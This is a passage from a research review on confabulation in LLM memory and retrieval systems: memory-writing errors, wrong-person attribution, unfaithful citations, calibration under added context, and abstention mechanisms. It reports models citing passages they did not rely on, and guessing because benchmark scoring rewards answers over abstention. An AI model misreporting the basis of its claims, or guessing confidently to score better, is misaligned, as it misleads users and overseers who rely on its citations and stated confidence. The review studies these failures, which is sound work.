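*MemTrace* (2026), which traces wrong answers back to their source, also finds that errors enter at different steps in different systems. Mem0 and two other systems often failed at retrieval, partly because the search returned only ten memories. All the systems gave some wrong answers even after the search had found related memories, so fixing the store and the search would not have prevented every error.

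### Answers to questions the conversation never covered

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, tried to trace the errors that matter most for confabulation, which are specific answers to questions that the conversation can't answer. They sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given about the LoCoMo conversations. Some of these were errors on answerable questions. For the unanswerable ones, GPT-5.2 looked for the source of the false answer and chose from seven categories. Its instructions illustrated each category with an invented example:

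| Step | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the memory | Invented memory | Nobody mentions a job, but the store says the user is a senior manager at Google |
| Writing the memory | Inference stored as fact | "Stressed at work lately" becomes an anxiety disorder |
| Retrieval | Related memories with no answer | Notes about exercise and a health check-up lead to the answer that the user's blood type is O+ |
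| Retrieval | Partial evidence stretched too far | "Managing a chronic condition" becomes a daily dose of metformin |
| Answering | General knowledge used as personal fact | The model names a popular book as the user's favourite |
| Answering | Failure to notice that information is missing | The model gives the user two siblings |
| Answering | Invented reasoning | A remark that commuting takes time becomes a strong preference for remote work |

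The blood-type answer shows the danger of near misses well, but it is an example for the grader, not a memory system's output.

When unanswerable questions were answered, GPT-5.2 traced the error to the writing of memories in 97.7% of cases and to retrieval or answering in the other 2.3%. It traced 63.8% of errors on answerable questions to retrieval, usually because the search missed the right memory or ranked a worse one higher.

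The 97.7% is hard to interpret because of the order of the checks. The grader first checks whether the false answer could have come from any entry in the store, even one that is "only loosely related". It considers retrieval only if no entry fits. But everything the search returns is also in the store, including the notes about exercise and the check-up, so the grader could count the blood-type answer as a writing error even though both notes are true. People who checked the detailed labels agreed with 93% of them, but their agreement doesn't resolve this problem if they followed the same order.

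A better test would be to correct or remove the suspect memory and ask the question again. If the model still gives a blood type, the memory wasn't the cause.

### Cleaner memories without fewer false answers

Ha and colleagues believe that many of these errors come from mixing different kinds of memory. Suppose a system's memory contains a note that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system might generalize this to "ibuprofen works for headaches" and later retrieve that claim for a user with asthma, without the warning that ibuprofen can trigger asthma symptoms.

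The paper's remedy, also called MemGuard, keeps separate stores for stable facts, dated events and recurring habits. A language model splits each conversation into single facts, checks once for any it missed, and compares each fact only with entries of the same kind. When a question comes in, the model estimates which kinds of memory are needed and divides the search among the stores. Links between related facts let the search also retrieve a relevant memory of another kind, such as the asthma warning.

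The researchers ran this on *HaluMem*, first with GPT-4.1 mini and then, on a 20% sample, with GPT-4o, the model that the earlier systems had used:

| | Accuracy of stored memories | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system on each measure | 61.9% | 67.2% | 15.2% |
| MemGuard with GPT-4.1 mini | 89.5% | 59.5% | 16.3% |
| MemGuard with GPT-4o, 20% sample | 74.5% | 63.4% | 16.9% |

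The stored memories were much more accurate, although the gain over the best earlier system shrank from 27.7 points to 12.7 when both used the same model. The false-answer rate was no better than MemOS's. Ha and colleagues point out that their method cleans up the memories but doesn't control how the model uses them. But if errors in writing memories caused nearly all false answers to unanswerable questions, we'd expect such a large improvement in the memories to show up in the answers. One reason it might not is that only 828 of the 3,467 questions ask about something the user never mentioned.

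Ha and colleagues found that MemGuard did better than a rival system, A-Mem, on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions. With GPT-4o mini, MemGuard correctly declined to answer 89.5% of them, compared with 68.8% for A-Mem. With GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 75.1% and 64.4%. MemGuard's prompt included instructions on when to reply "Not answerable", including when the memories were about a different person, so some of the gain may come from the prompt if A-Mem ran without it.

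They also varied how many memories the model received for each question. As the number rose, the average score on LoCoMo improved, but the score on unanswerable questions fell. This is some of the more direct evidence that more personal context can make a model less likely to abstain, because only the amount of retrieved text changed. But the extra memories were less relevant than the others, so the result may not apply when all the memories are relevant.

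### True details about the wrong person

A system can store a true detail and attach it to the wrong person. *VoxMem* (2026), a test of memory in models that process speech, treats this as a separate class of error, in which the model attributes real content from a conversation to the wrong speaker, session or fact. A grader has to check the conversation to find such errors, because the answer contains nothing invented.

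Wrong attributions are easiest to measure when people share a first name. In Deng and Sinchaisri's test, 145 inputs (12.1%) contained a value that belonged to someone else with the same name. All 145 came from the 223 requests with an ambiguous name, a rate of 65% for those requests. In 94 of the 145, the right person's fact came first and the namesake's appeared further down, so checking only the top result would have missed it.

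Recording who took part in each conversation helps, but filtering too strictly hides facts about other people. When Deng and Sinchaisri kept only facts about the person the user was writing to, all the wrong-person values disappeared, but the system could find only 2.0% of the facts about anyone else. A more flexible rule also used information about which people the user's contacts talk about and who had come up recently. With this rule, wrong-person values fell to 3.2%, and the system still found 98.5% of the facts about third parties.

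This rule needs the system to know that there are two people. When the researchers put ten LoCoMo conversations into one store, both speakers named John became the single entry "john", leaving only one entry to choose from. For questions about speakers with a shared name, 54.3% of inputs contained a line from a namesake's conversation. A filter based on the participants lowered this to 30.1%. A real product shouldn't mix strangers' conversations this way, so these figures are more useful as a stress test than as an estimate for ordinary users.

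The same problem affects abstention. Deng and Sinchaisri made 60 requests for facts that the store didn't contain, and every search method without a check for missing answers returned another person's value. If Barbara asks when her colleague Alex's standup is, and the store has only a different Alex's standup, the model receives the wrong Alex's time and could confidently repeat it. A check specific to the six kinds of fact in the test returned nothing for all 60 requests, while a more general check didn't catch any.

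Mistaking a relative's details for the user's is a different error, because names don't help to tell the two people apart. "My son has ADHD", for example, contains no name. If extraction drops "my son", the memory becomes false. If the memory is correct but the model applies it to the parent, the model has confabulated. The Hindustan Times case, in which a chatbot treated a child's ADHD as the parent's, shows that this error can happen, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

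Chen and colleagues' results suggest that relationships are hard to store. Five of the six systems they tested recorded the user's relationships less accurately than the user's own traits. Supermemory, for example, got 20.7% of relationships right compared with 32.1% of traits. But these scores count missing memories as well as wrong ones, so they don't measure how often a system records a relative's detail as the user's.

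### Whether a source supports a claim and whether the model used it

Some assistants list the memories or documents behind an answer, which should help users catch wrong attributions, but a citation to a real document can still be misleading.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document was also in the model's input and helped cause the model to write the statement.

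A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite any document that contains the word. If the document happens to give Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the model didn't use the document to produce the answer. If the document is about Berlin's nightlife, the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this after-the-fact citation post-rationalization and report that it accounted for up to 57% of citations in their experiments.

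Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model answered from five retrieved passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again.

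In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The model moved its citations to the passage with the planted words for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the claims in three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. Without those words, it would have cited these passages for none of the claims, apart from a handful of cases with repeated sentences. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to find correct answers did no better. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

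Without Khan and Bhuyan's control, a high rate can be meaningless. In another version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage somewhere in their text 79% to 90% of the time, but the original answers had cited it every time, before the words were planted. According to Khan and Bhuyan, Wallat and colleagues reported their rates without such a control, so the planted words may not account for the whole 57%.

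Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, which is more than their test shows. The test measures how easily four words copied from the answer can move a citation, and ordinary passages contain no such copied words. The original citation to the article about Ledger may have been faithful. The test does show that a model will sometimes cite a passage with almost no evidence for its claim when a better one is available.

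An assistant can also cite a memory that doesn't support its claim. Suppose it tells Barbara that she manages a team and cites the chat about her promotion. Barbara can read the chat and see that the citation is wrong, because the chat doesn't mention a team. To find out whether the chat still led the model to make the claim, a tester has to remove it and ask again. If the model still says she manages a team, it probably relied on something else, such as another memory or a general association between senior titles and management.

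Citations that are correct but unfaithful are mostly a concern for questions about the world, because a correct and specific answer about the user usually has to come from the input. For questions about the user, the greater risk is that the model guesses and cites a real memory as support.

### Recording who said what

A memory could include a record of its source, such as "Barbara said this on 3 May" or "the assistant inferred this from her promotion". The model could then state the first as fact and present the second as a guess or ask about it. The record would also let the system delete an inference when the statement it was based on turns out to be wrong.

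Without such a record, errors can outlast the conversation that produced them, as in MirageBench, where a model kept inferences after the user had contradicted them. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) compares two ways an error can persist over several turns: through the updated memory and through its influence on later questions. The memory typically contributed more. Repairing the memory worked better than repairing the questions alone, and repairing both removed nearly all of the remaining error.

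Labeling stored entries by origin would also change what counts as confabulation. If the store contains only "manages a team", a model that repeats this is supported by its input. If the entry is marked as an inference, a model that states it as fact goes beyond its input, and the tester can count this as the model's own error.

Ha and colleagues came close to testing this. When the model writes memories, their instructions require it to skip unverified inferences, never mix information about different people in one entry, and mark anything ambiguous as uncertain. But they tested these instructions only as part of the whole system, so we don't know how much each contributed. Their formal description of a stored memory includes a title, details, a type and a date, but not the uncertainty mark, so the mark may never reach the answering model.

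Bensal and colleagues used a related remedy, a summary of both sides of the conversation, but it didn't label individual facts. Deng and Sinchaisri's rule used a record of who was present, which can help identify the person a fact is about but can't establish whether anyone said it.

*HaluMem* already has the material for a direct test of speaker labels. A tester could give a model the same memories twice, including some of the assistant's false remarks, and label the speaker of each memory only the second time. If the labels work, the model should repeat fewer of the false remarks as fact. The tester would also have to check that the labels don't make the model doubt what the user really said.

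## Does added context make models more confident than they should be?

A wrong answer about Barbara's job title does less harm if the model adds that it isn't sure. Added text may reduce a model's errors but make it more certain of the ones it still makes. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found this pattern when they gave a small model a search tool. Other experiments with retrieved text have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure confidence in different ways. No published study seems to have compared a model's confidence with and without personal context.

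### Four ways to read confidence

Suppose a model tells a user that a dentist appointment is on Tuesday. A tester can ask the model how likely this is to be right, and it might reply "90%". The tester can also ask the original question 20 times and count the answers that name Tuesday. If 12 do, agreement is 60%. Someone with access to the model's internal numbers can read the probability it gave to the word "Tuesday", or ask it whether the answer is true and read the probability it gives to "True". The tester can also look for hedges in the reply, such as "I think" or "probably".

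These measures can differ widely for the same model. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B guess a city from a growing list of clues. It was right 14.5% of the time. Its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 75 percentage points, while agreement between repeated answers differed from it by 38. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) suggests that such differences may arise because the model seems to compute its stated confidence after finishing the answer, without relying much on the signals that produced the answer's first word.

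Stated confidence is easy to collect but often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are better calibrated when the answer they are rating appears in the user's message than when it appears as their own. So a tester should ask for confidence in exactly the same way in every arm of the experiment.

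### Expected calibration error

Calibration is the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence, typically ten, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right:

*ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|*

Here *nₘ* is the number of answers in band *m* and *N* is the total number of answers. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points, and the ECE is 0.20. If it also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, that band has no gap, and the ECE for all 200 answers is 0.10.

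Expected calibration error (ECE) uses absolute values, so it counts underconfidence as much as overconfidence. A tester should also report average confidence minus accuracy, which shows the direction of the error. A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence is useful for spotting errors. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

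A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) measures confidence from the probabilities of the answer's first word and reports AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.89 on two question sets. On a harder medical set, they were 0.45 to 0.47.

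### Answer options are not retrieved passages

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) appears to show that distracting text improves calibration. Chhikara asked six models 4,326 short factual questions, first alone and then with "distractors". GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037, and Llama 3 8B's from 0.810 to 0.361.

But the distractors were three wrong answer options, shuffled into a list with the right answer. This turned an open question into a multiple-choice one, which is a very different task from reading passages that may not contain the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and Llama's from 5% to 44%. These gains are nearly as large as the falls in ECE, so the models' stated confidence may hardly have changed. The experiment shows that calibration can improve because a task got easier, but it isn't evidence about retrieval or memory.

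### Passages that don't help

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question and asked for an answer and a percentage confidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) across four datasets was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. That is poor calibration, but the study didn't test the models without passages, so we can't say whether retrieval made calibration worse.

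Their controlled experiment is more informative. Two of the models answered questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, and Bamboogle, a smaller question set. In every arm the model had one passage supporting the right answer, and in some arms it also had two unhelpful passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote.

When the extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, but calibration error rose by 31.6% for one model and 35.1% for the other (apparently percentage points). Average confidence went up when the extra passages were irrelevant, or were on the right subject but lacked the answer, even though neither kind gave the model a reason to be more certain. The extra passages also made the input longer, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

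Extra text doesn't always raise confidence. *URAG* (2026) added ten randomly chosen documents to the ten that a search had returned. On two of three datasets, most of the retrieval methods became less accurate and less certain. On the third, which the model already handled well without retrieval, the random documents had little effect.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, included the arm without context that Liu and colleagues' experiment lacked. They tested Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones. The unhelpful passages were near misses, chosen because they resembled the question. The researchers scored calibration with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The table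 shows one of their four ways of asking for stated confidence and one of their three measures of agreement:

| | No context | Ten unhelpful passages | One helpful and nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stated confidence | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, stated confidence | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |
| Qwen, agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that unhelpful passages make models overconfident. They base this on agreement, which gave worse scores with unhelpful passages in five of six comparisons. The percentages that models stated as their confidence point to the opposite result, with better scores for unhelpful passages in all eight comparisons.

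The scores in the table also leave out every question the model declined to answer, and the passages changed which questions it declined, so the two scores describe different sets of answers. In a related test, Qwen declined 2.7% of questions without context and 36.3% with ten unhelpful passages. The passages made it decline questions it could have answered, and the accuracy of the answers it did give fell from 41% to 17%. An assistant can therefore be too cautious on some questions and too confident on others.

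A misleading claim may have a stronger effect than an unhelpful passage. *The Civilization Framework* (2026) reports an experiment in which models with limited ways to check facts averaged 45.5% confidence and were right 32.5% of the time. When they saw an incorrect claim first, their confidence rose to 69.2% but their accuracy was almost unchanged, at 34.0%. The paper labels this result exploratory and doesn't correct for the number of comparisons, so the experiment needs repeating.

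### One fact out of three

Incomplete text might be more dangerous than irrelevant text if the model builds on it and invents the rest. Lathkar (2026) claims to have found this in *Anchored Confabulation*. He had Claude Sonnet answer 160 Musique questions, each requiring three facts, from retrieved passages to which he added none, one, two or all three of those facts. A score for confident errors rose from 0.613 with no added facts to 0.656 with one, then fell to 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

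The evidence for the rise is weak. With 160 questions, the standard error of each score is at least 0.04, about the size of the rise. The paper tests whether each score differs from 0.5, but not whether 0.656 differs from 0.613. Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise.

The score is also indirect. It records whether confidence was higher on questions where a more elaborate search method had previously beaten a simple one, not whether the answers were wrong. Lathkar measured confidence by counting hedges and proper names, which he acknowledges reflects the style of an answer more than gaps in knowledge. An added fact may put another name in the answer without making the model more certain. A partial record could plausibly encourage a model to make things up, but a better test would mark each answer right or wrong and ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

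### How a better average can hide worse calibration

When added text contains the answers to most questions, accuracy rises and the average gap between confidence and accuracy usually shrinks. This can happen even if the model becomes much more overconfident about the remaining questions. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions, and the context is sufficient for 60 of them:

| | Without context: right | Without context: confidence | Gap | With context: right | With context: confidence | Gap |
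|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions the context answers | 33% | 70% | 37 | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| 40 questions it doesn't answer | 25% | 70% | 45 | 25% | 90% | 65 |
| All 100 | 30% | 70% | 40 | 67% | 93% | 26 |

Adding context lowers the overall calibration error from 40 points to 26. But on the 40 questions that the context doesn't answer, accuracy stays at 25% while confidence rises by 20 points. A user who relied on the overall figure would trust the model more on these questions, even though its confidence has become less reliable there.

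Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on difficult tests and underconfident on easy ones. Context that supplies the answer makes a hard question easy, so it should reduce average overconfidence even if the model gets no better at judging what it knows.

Xuan and colleagues came closest to separating the questions that search didn't help. They tested Qwen2.5-3B with no search, with instructions to use a search tool, and after training to use one. They then compared its confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three settings:

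| | NQ: accuracy | NQ: confidence when wrong | HotPotQA: accuracy | HotPotQA: confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 15.5% | 87.9% | 18.7% | 85.9% |
| Instructed to search | 34.3% | 90.1% | 22.4% | 91.1% |
| Trained to search | 43.1% | 94.8% | 27.4% | 96.7% |

On NQ, the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank, because accuracy nearly tripled while confidence in the persistent errors rose by seven points. If the model was about 88% confident on all NQ questions without search, it was overconfident by about 72 points. With training, it would have been overconfident by only 57 points even if it had been 100% confident on every question.

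The rise in confidence from no search to trained search was statistically significant. But trained search changed the model itself as well as giving it passages to read, and the adopted version of the training rewarded right answers without penalizing confidence in wrong ones. Search without training had a smaller effect, 2.2 points on NQ and 5.2 on HotPotQA. These results also come from one very small model, whose confidence was far too high even without search.

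Some of the persistent errors may have occurred even though the search had found the answer. To separate those cases, researchers would need to label the retrieved text for each question as sufficient or insufficient, as Joren and colleagues did, and report calibration for each group. They would also need to use the same questions in every arm.

The effect of search may also vary by subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a forecasting test, found that search helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and science.

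### Personal context has no such measurement yet

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on personal memory. It introduces 541 cases in which a fictional user's memories conflict and the question doesn't settle which one applies. For example, a user asks for the fastest way to reach Greg about a work update, but the memories show that this depends on the kind of work under way, which the user hasn't mentioned. Two judge models rated how well each answer's expressed certainty fitted the evidence, on a scale from 0 to 4.

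When the memories described a habit that had changed repeatedly, the answers' average rating for appropriate certainty was only 0.65 to 1.03. They scored about 3.5 for sticking to the memories, so the models generally described the user's history accurately but were too certain about what it implied.

The researchers also varied the number of extra memories on the same subject in 60 of the cases. Going from zero to six extra memories lowered the average certainty rating from 2.12 to 2.02 in GPT-5.4's ratings and from 2.22 to 2.05 in Claude Opus 4.7's. Both drops are small. They also don't show how certain the models would have been without any memory, because every answer drew on the conflicting memories.

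*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) includes a condition without user history for 50 fictional users. But it appears to use "calibration" to mean how well a model distinguishes facts present in a user's history from absent ones, not how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. In MirageBench, Sun and colleagues had models audit their own claims about a user, which also differs from stating the probability of being right. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system, lists calibrated confidence as future work.

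The document experiments can't fill this gap, because a model without personal context should have almost no confidence in a specific claim about the user. When a question about the user is unanswerable, the model's confidence in its answer should equal the chance that a guess is right. For the weekday of a dentist appointment, that chance is about 20% if the dentist works Monday to Friday.

Suppose a model pressed for a best guess gives "Tuesday" 25% confidence with no context and 80% after reading chats about the user's toothache. If such guesses are right 20% of the time in both cases, its overconfidence has risen from 5 points to 60. To check whether the details about the user caused the rise, a tester could add a condition with an uninformative conversation of the same length. Zhang and colleagues used a similar control in their guessing games, replacing a real clue with the exchange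 "Is this a valid hint?" and "Yes."

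## Why might added context have these effects?

Suppose a model declines to guess the day of a user's dentist appointment, but says "Tuesday" after reading about the user's toothache. The details may make the user seem familiar, which could switch off the model's tendency to decline. Training may have rewarded the model for guessing. The model may take the text as a sign that it contains the answer. Or the text may override what the model would otherwise have said.

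Researchers have found the familiarity mechanism inside models, but only for names the models learned in training. More evidence supports the idea that supplied text overrides what a model learned in training, but this can't explain an invented appointment, because the model had learned no answer for the text to override.

### Familiar names and the default to decline

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model produces these replies. The researchers, from Anthropic, built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", patterns of internal activity that often match a recognizable concept. They mapped which features strengthened or weakened others, then altered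 those features in the original model to check the map.

The model appears to decline to answer by default. Any message in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which make an apology more likely. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin activates other features that strengthen this effect. Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. The model's associations between Jordan and basketball then determine the reply.

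The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes began its answer with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism.

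The study's most relevant example for personal context is a question the model can't answer about a person whose name it recognizes. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers, it declined to answer. Several known-answer features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. So recognizing a name can be enough to weaken the model's default of declining, even if it doesn't know the particular fact.

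Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, and scored each feature by

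*s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)*

Across all four subjects, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. One unknown-name feature responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan", while a known-name feature responded to the correct versions.

To test whether the features affect behavior, the researchers changed the model's internal state *x* by adding a multiple of a feature's direction *d*:

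*x_new = x + αd*

The experiment used 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of them, and preventing the model from using that feature made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. By contrast, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering suppressed abstention as easily as it induced it.

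The features also affected how the model looked up facts. Some of its components, called attention heads, copy information from a name to the place where the model writes its answer. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for a known name.

### Can memory make a user familiar?

If ten saved facts about Barbara activate the same features as a famous name, the model might stop declining questions about her that the facts don't answer. No published study seems to have tested this hypothesis.

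There are two reasons to doubt this mechanism. First, the features in both studies distinguish names that the model learned about in training from names that it didn't, so a name that first appears in the input might remain unfamiliar however many facts come with it. Second, users rarely name themselves. "When is my dentist appointment?" contains no name for such a feature to respond to, so the mechanism would have to extend to words like "my".

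*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also found evidence against a simple link between fame and error. On questions about scientists that had a right and a wrong candidate, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2% for one GPT setting and from 34.2% to 17.4% for one Claude setting, but it should have risen if familiarity alone misled models. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis about users, because models usually know a lot about famous people, and that knowledge helps them rule out a wrong candidate. Knowing a user's favourite food doesn't help a model work out when the user's dentist appointment is.

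A researcher could test the hypothesis directly in Gemma 2 by describing an invented person in ten sentences, then asking a question the sentences don't answer. If the unknown-name feature responds less to the person's name with the description than without it, the facts have made the name more familiar to the model. The researcher would then need to check whether the model also declines to answer less often.

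Other models may not decline by default in the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. They compared the highest-scoring word that would start an answer with the highest-scoring word that would start an abstention:

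*Δ = score of best answering word − score of best abstaining word*

A positive Δ means that the model is about to answer. The sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but on average it was zero or higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to typically about 5% of the model's components. Components that promoted answering acted in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Strengthening the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even a thousandfold increase in the abstaining components barely reduced unsupported answers.

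These models seem to lean towards answering and correct themselves afterwards, while Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and answers only if something overrides that default. The studies used different models and methods, so both accounts may be right. In either case, personal context could make a model more or less likely to answer. Nguyen and colleagues paired some of their unanswerable questions with passages that lacked the answer, but they didn't compare the same questions with and without the passages.

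### Why training may reward a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because training rewards guessing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. The researchers show that a model which can't tell true statements from false ones must also produce false ones:

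*error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ*

The misclassification rate is how often statements are wrongly classified as valid or false using the model's own probabilities, when half of them are valid. *V* is the set of valid responses and *E* is the set of errors. The ratio of *V* to *E* is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is usually small after pretraining. In a simplified case, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

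Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. Of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers.

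The arithmetic is correct, but it shows how to score well on such a test, not how developers train their models. Developers also reward other things. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every FreshQA question when it had no retrieved text, which would be a very poor strategy if only such scores mattered.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) raises a different objection, based on limited memory. To abstain at the right times, a model must distinguish the facts it knows from the many plausible statements that it doesn't. The paper treats this as checking whether a statement belongs to a stored set. When memory is limited, even the most efficient use of it leaves some falsehoods that look like stored facts. So better grading would reduce guessing, but it wouldn't remove every confident error. This objection matters less for questions about a user, because the relevant facts are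 in the input and don't have to fit in the model's trained memory.

Neither account explains why context would lead to *more* guessing. If right-or-wrong grading makes a guess worthwhile whenever *p* is above zero, it does so with or without added context. Kalai and colleagues point out that search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing when the search fails. Their argument implies that models with search will still guess, but not that search makes them guess more.

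The missing premise could be that the model answers only when its *estimate* of *p* is high enough, and that context raises the estimate without raising *p*. For example, a model that answers only when its estimate is at least 50% might start answering once chats about toothache have made it overconfident about Tuesday. Another possible premise is that training questions with supplied text usually had their answers in that text. Guesses would then have been rewarded more often with text than without it, and the model could have learned to answer whenever text is present.

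### Treating supplied text as relevant

People make a similar assumption in conversation. If a colleague asks a question and hands over a file, it's reasonable to think the file is relevant to the question. The philosopher Paul Grice described this as a rule that speakers should be relevant, and *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) applies the rule to user memories. A user's liking for Sichuan food may matter when they order dinner but not when they check the weather.

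A memory system breaks the rule whenever it returns the nearest memories whether or not they are useful. In a case from *PersistBench*, a user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and the system has a stored memory that the user nearly drowned and now fears deep water. The reply contains a warning about the phobia instead of recommendations.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, measured this kind of overuse with 1,700 questions based on conversations with 20 users. Some questions have nothing to do with the user's interests, and others seem related to them but aren't about the user. A third set tests whether the model accepts a plausible memory that isn't in its store. A judge model scored the replies, and higher scores mean less misuse of memory:

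| | Unrelated questions: no memory | Unrelated questions: retrieved memories | Seemingly related questions: no memory | Seemingly related questions: retrieved memories | False memories: no memory | False memories: retrieved memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 99.9 | 77.6 | 99.6 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 69.0 | 95.2 | 40.2 | 26.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9 | 73.0 | 97.6 | 62.4 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
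| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 70.9 | 98.2 | 59.0 | 33.9 | 25.8 |

The nearly perfect scores without memory are unsurprising, because a model can't bring up memories it doesn't have. Bringing up a real memory at the wrong time also isn't confabulation. A more informative result is that all four models, when they had memories, did worse on seemingly related questions than on unrelated ones. We'd expect this if models use text more when it looks relevant.

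The false-memory questions are closer to confabulation, because an answer that presents an event missing from the model's input as a memory is made up. All four models gave such answers more often with retrieved memories than without any. GPT-4o mini's score fell by over 40 points, while the other three started low and fell by about 8 to 11. A store full of real memories may make a false one seem plausible. But we would expect the same result if familiarity were the cause, so we can't tell from these scores which explanation is right.

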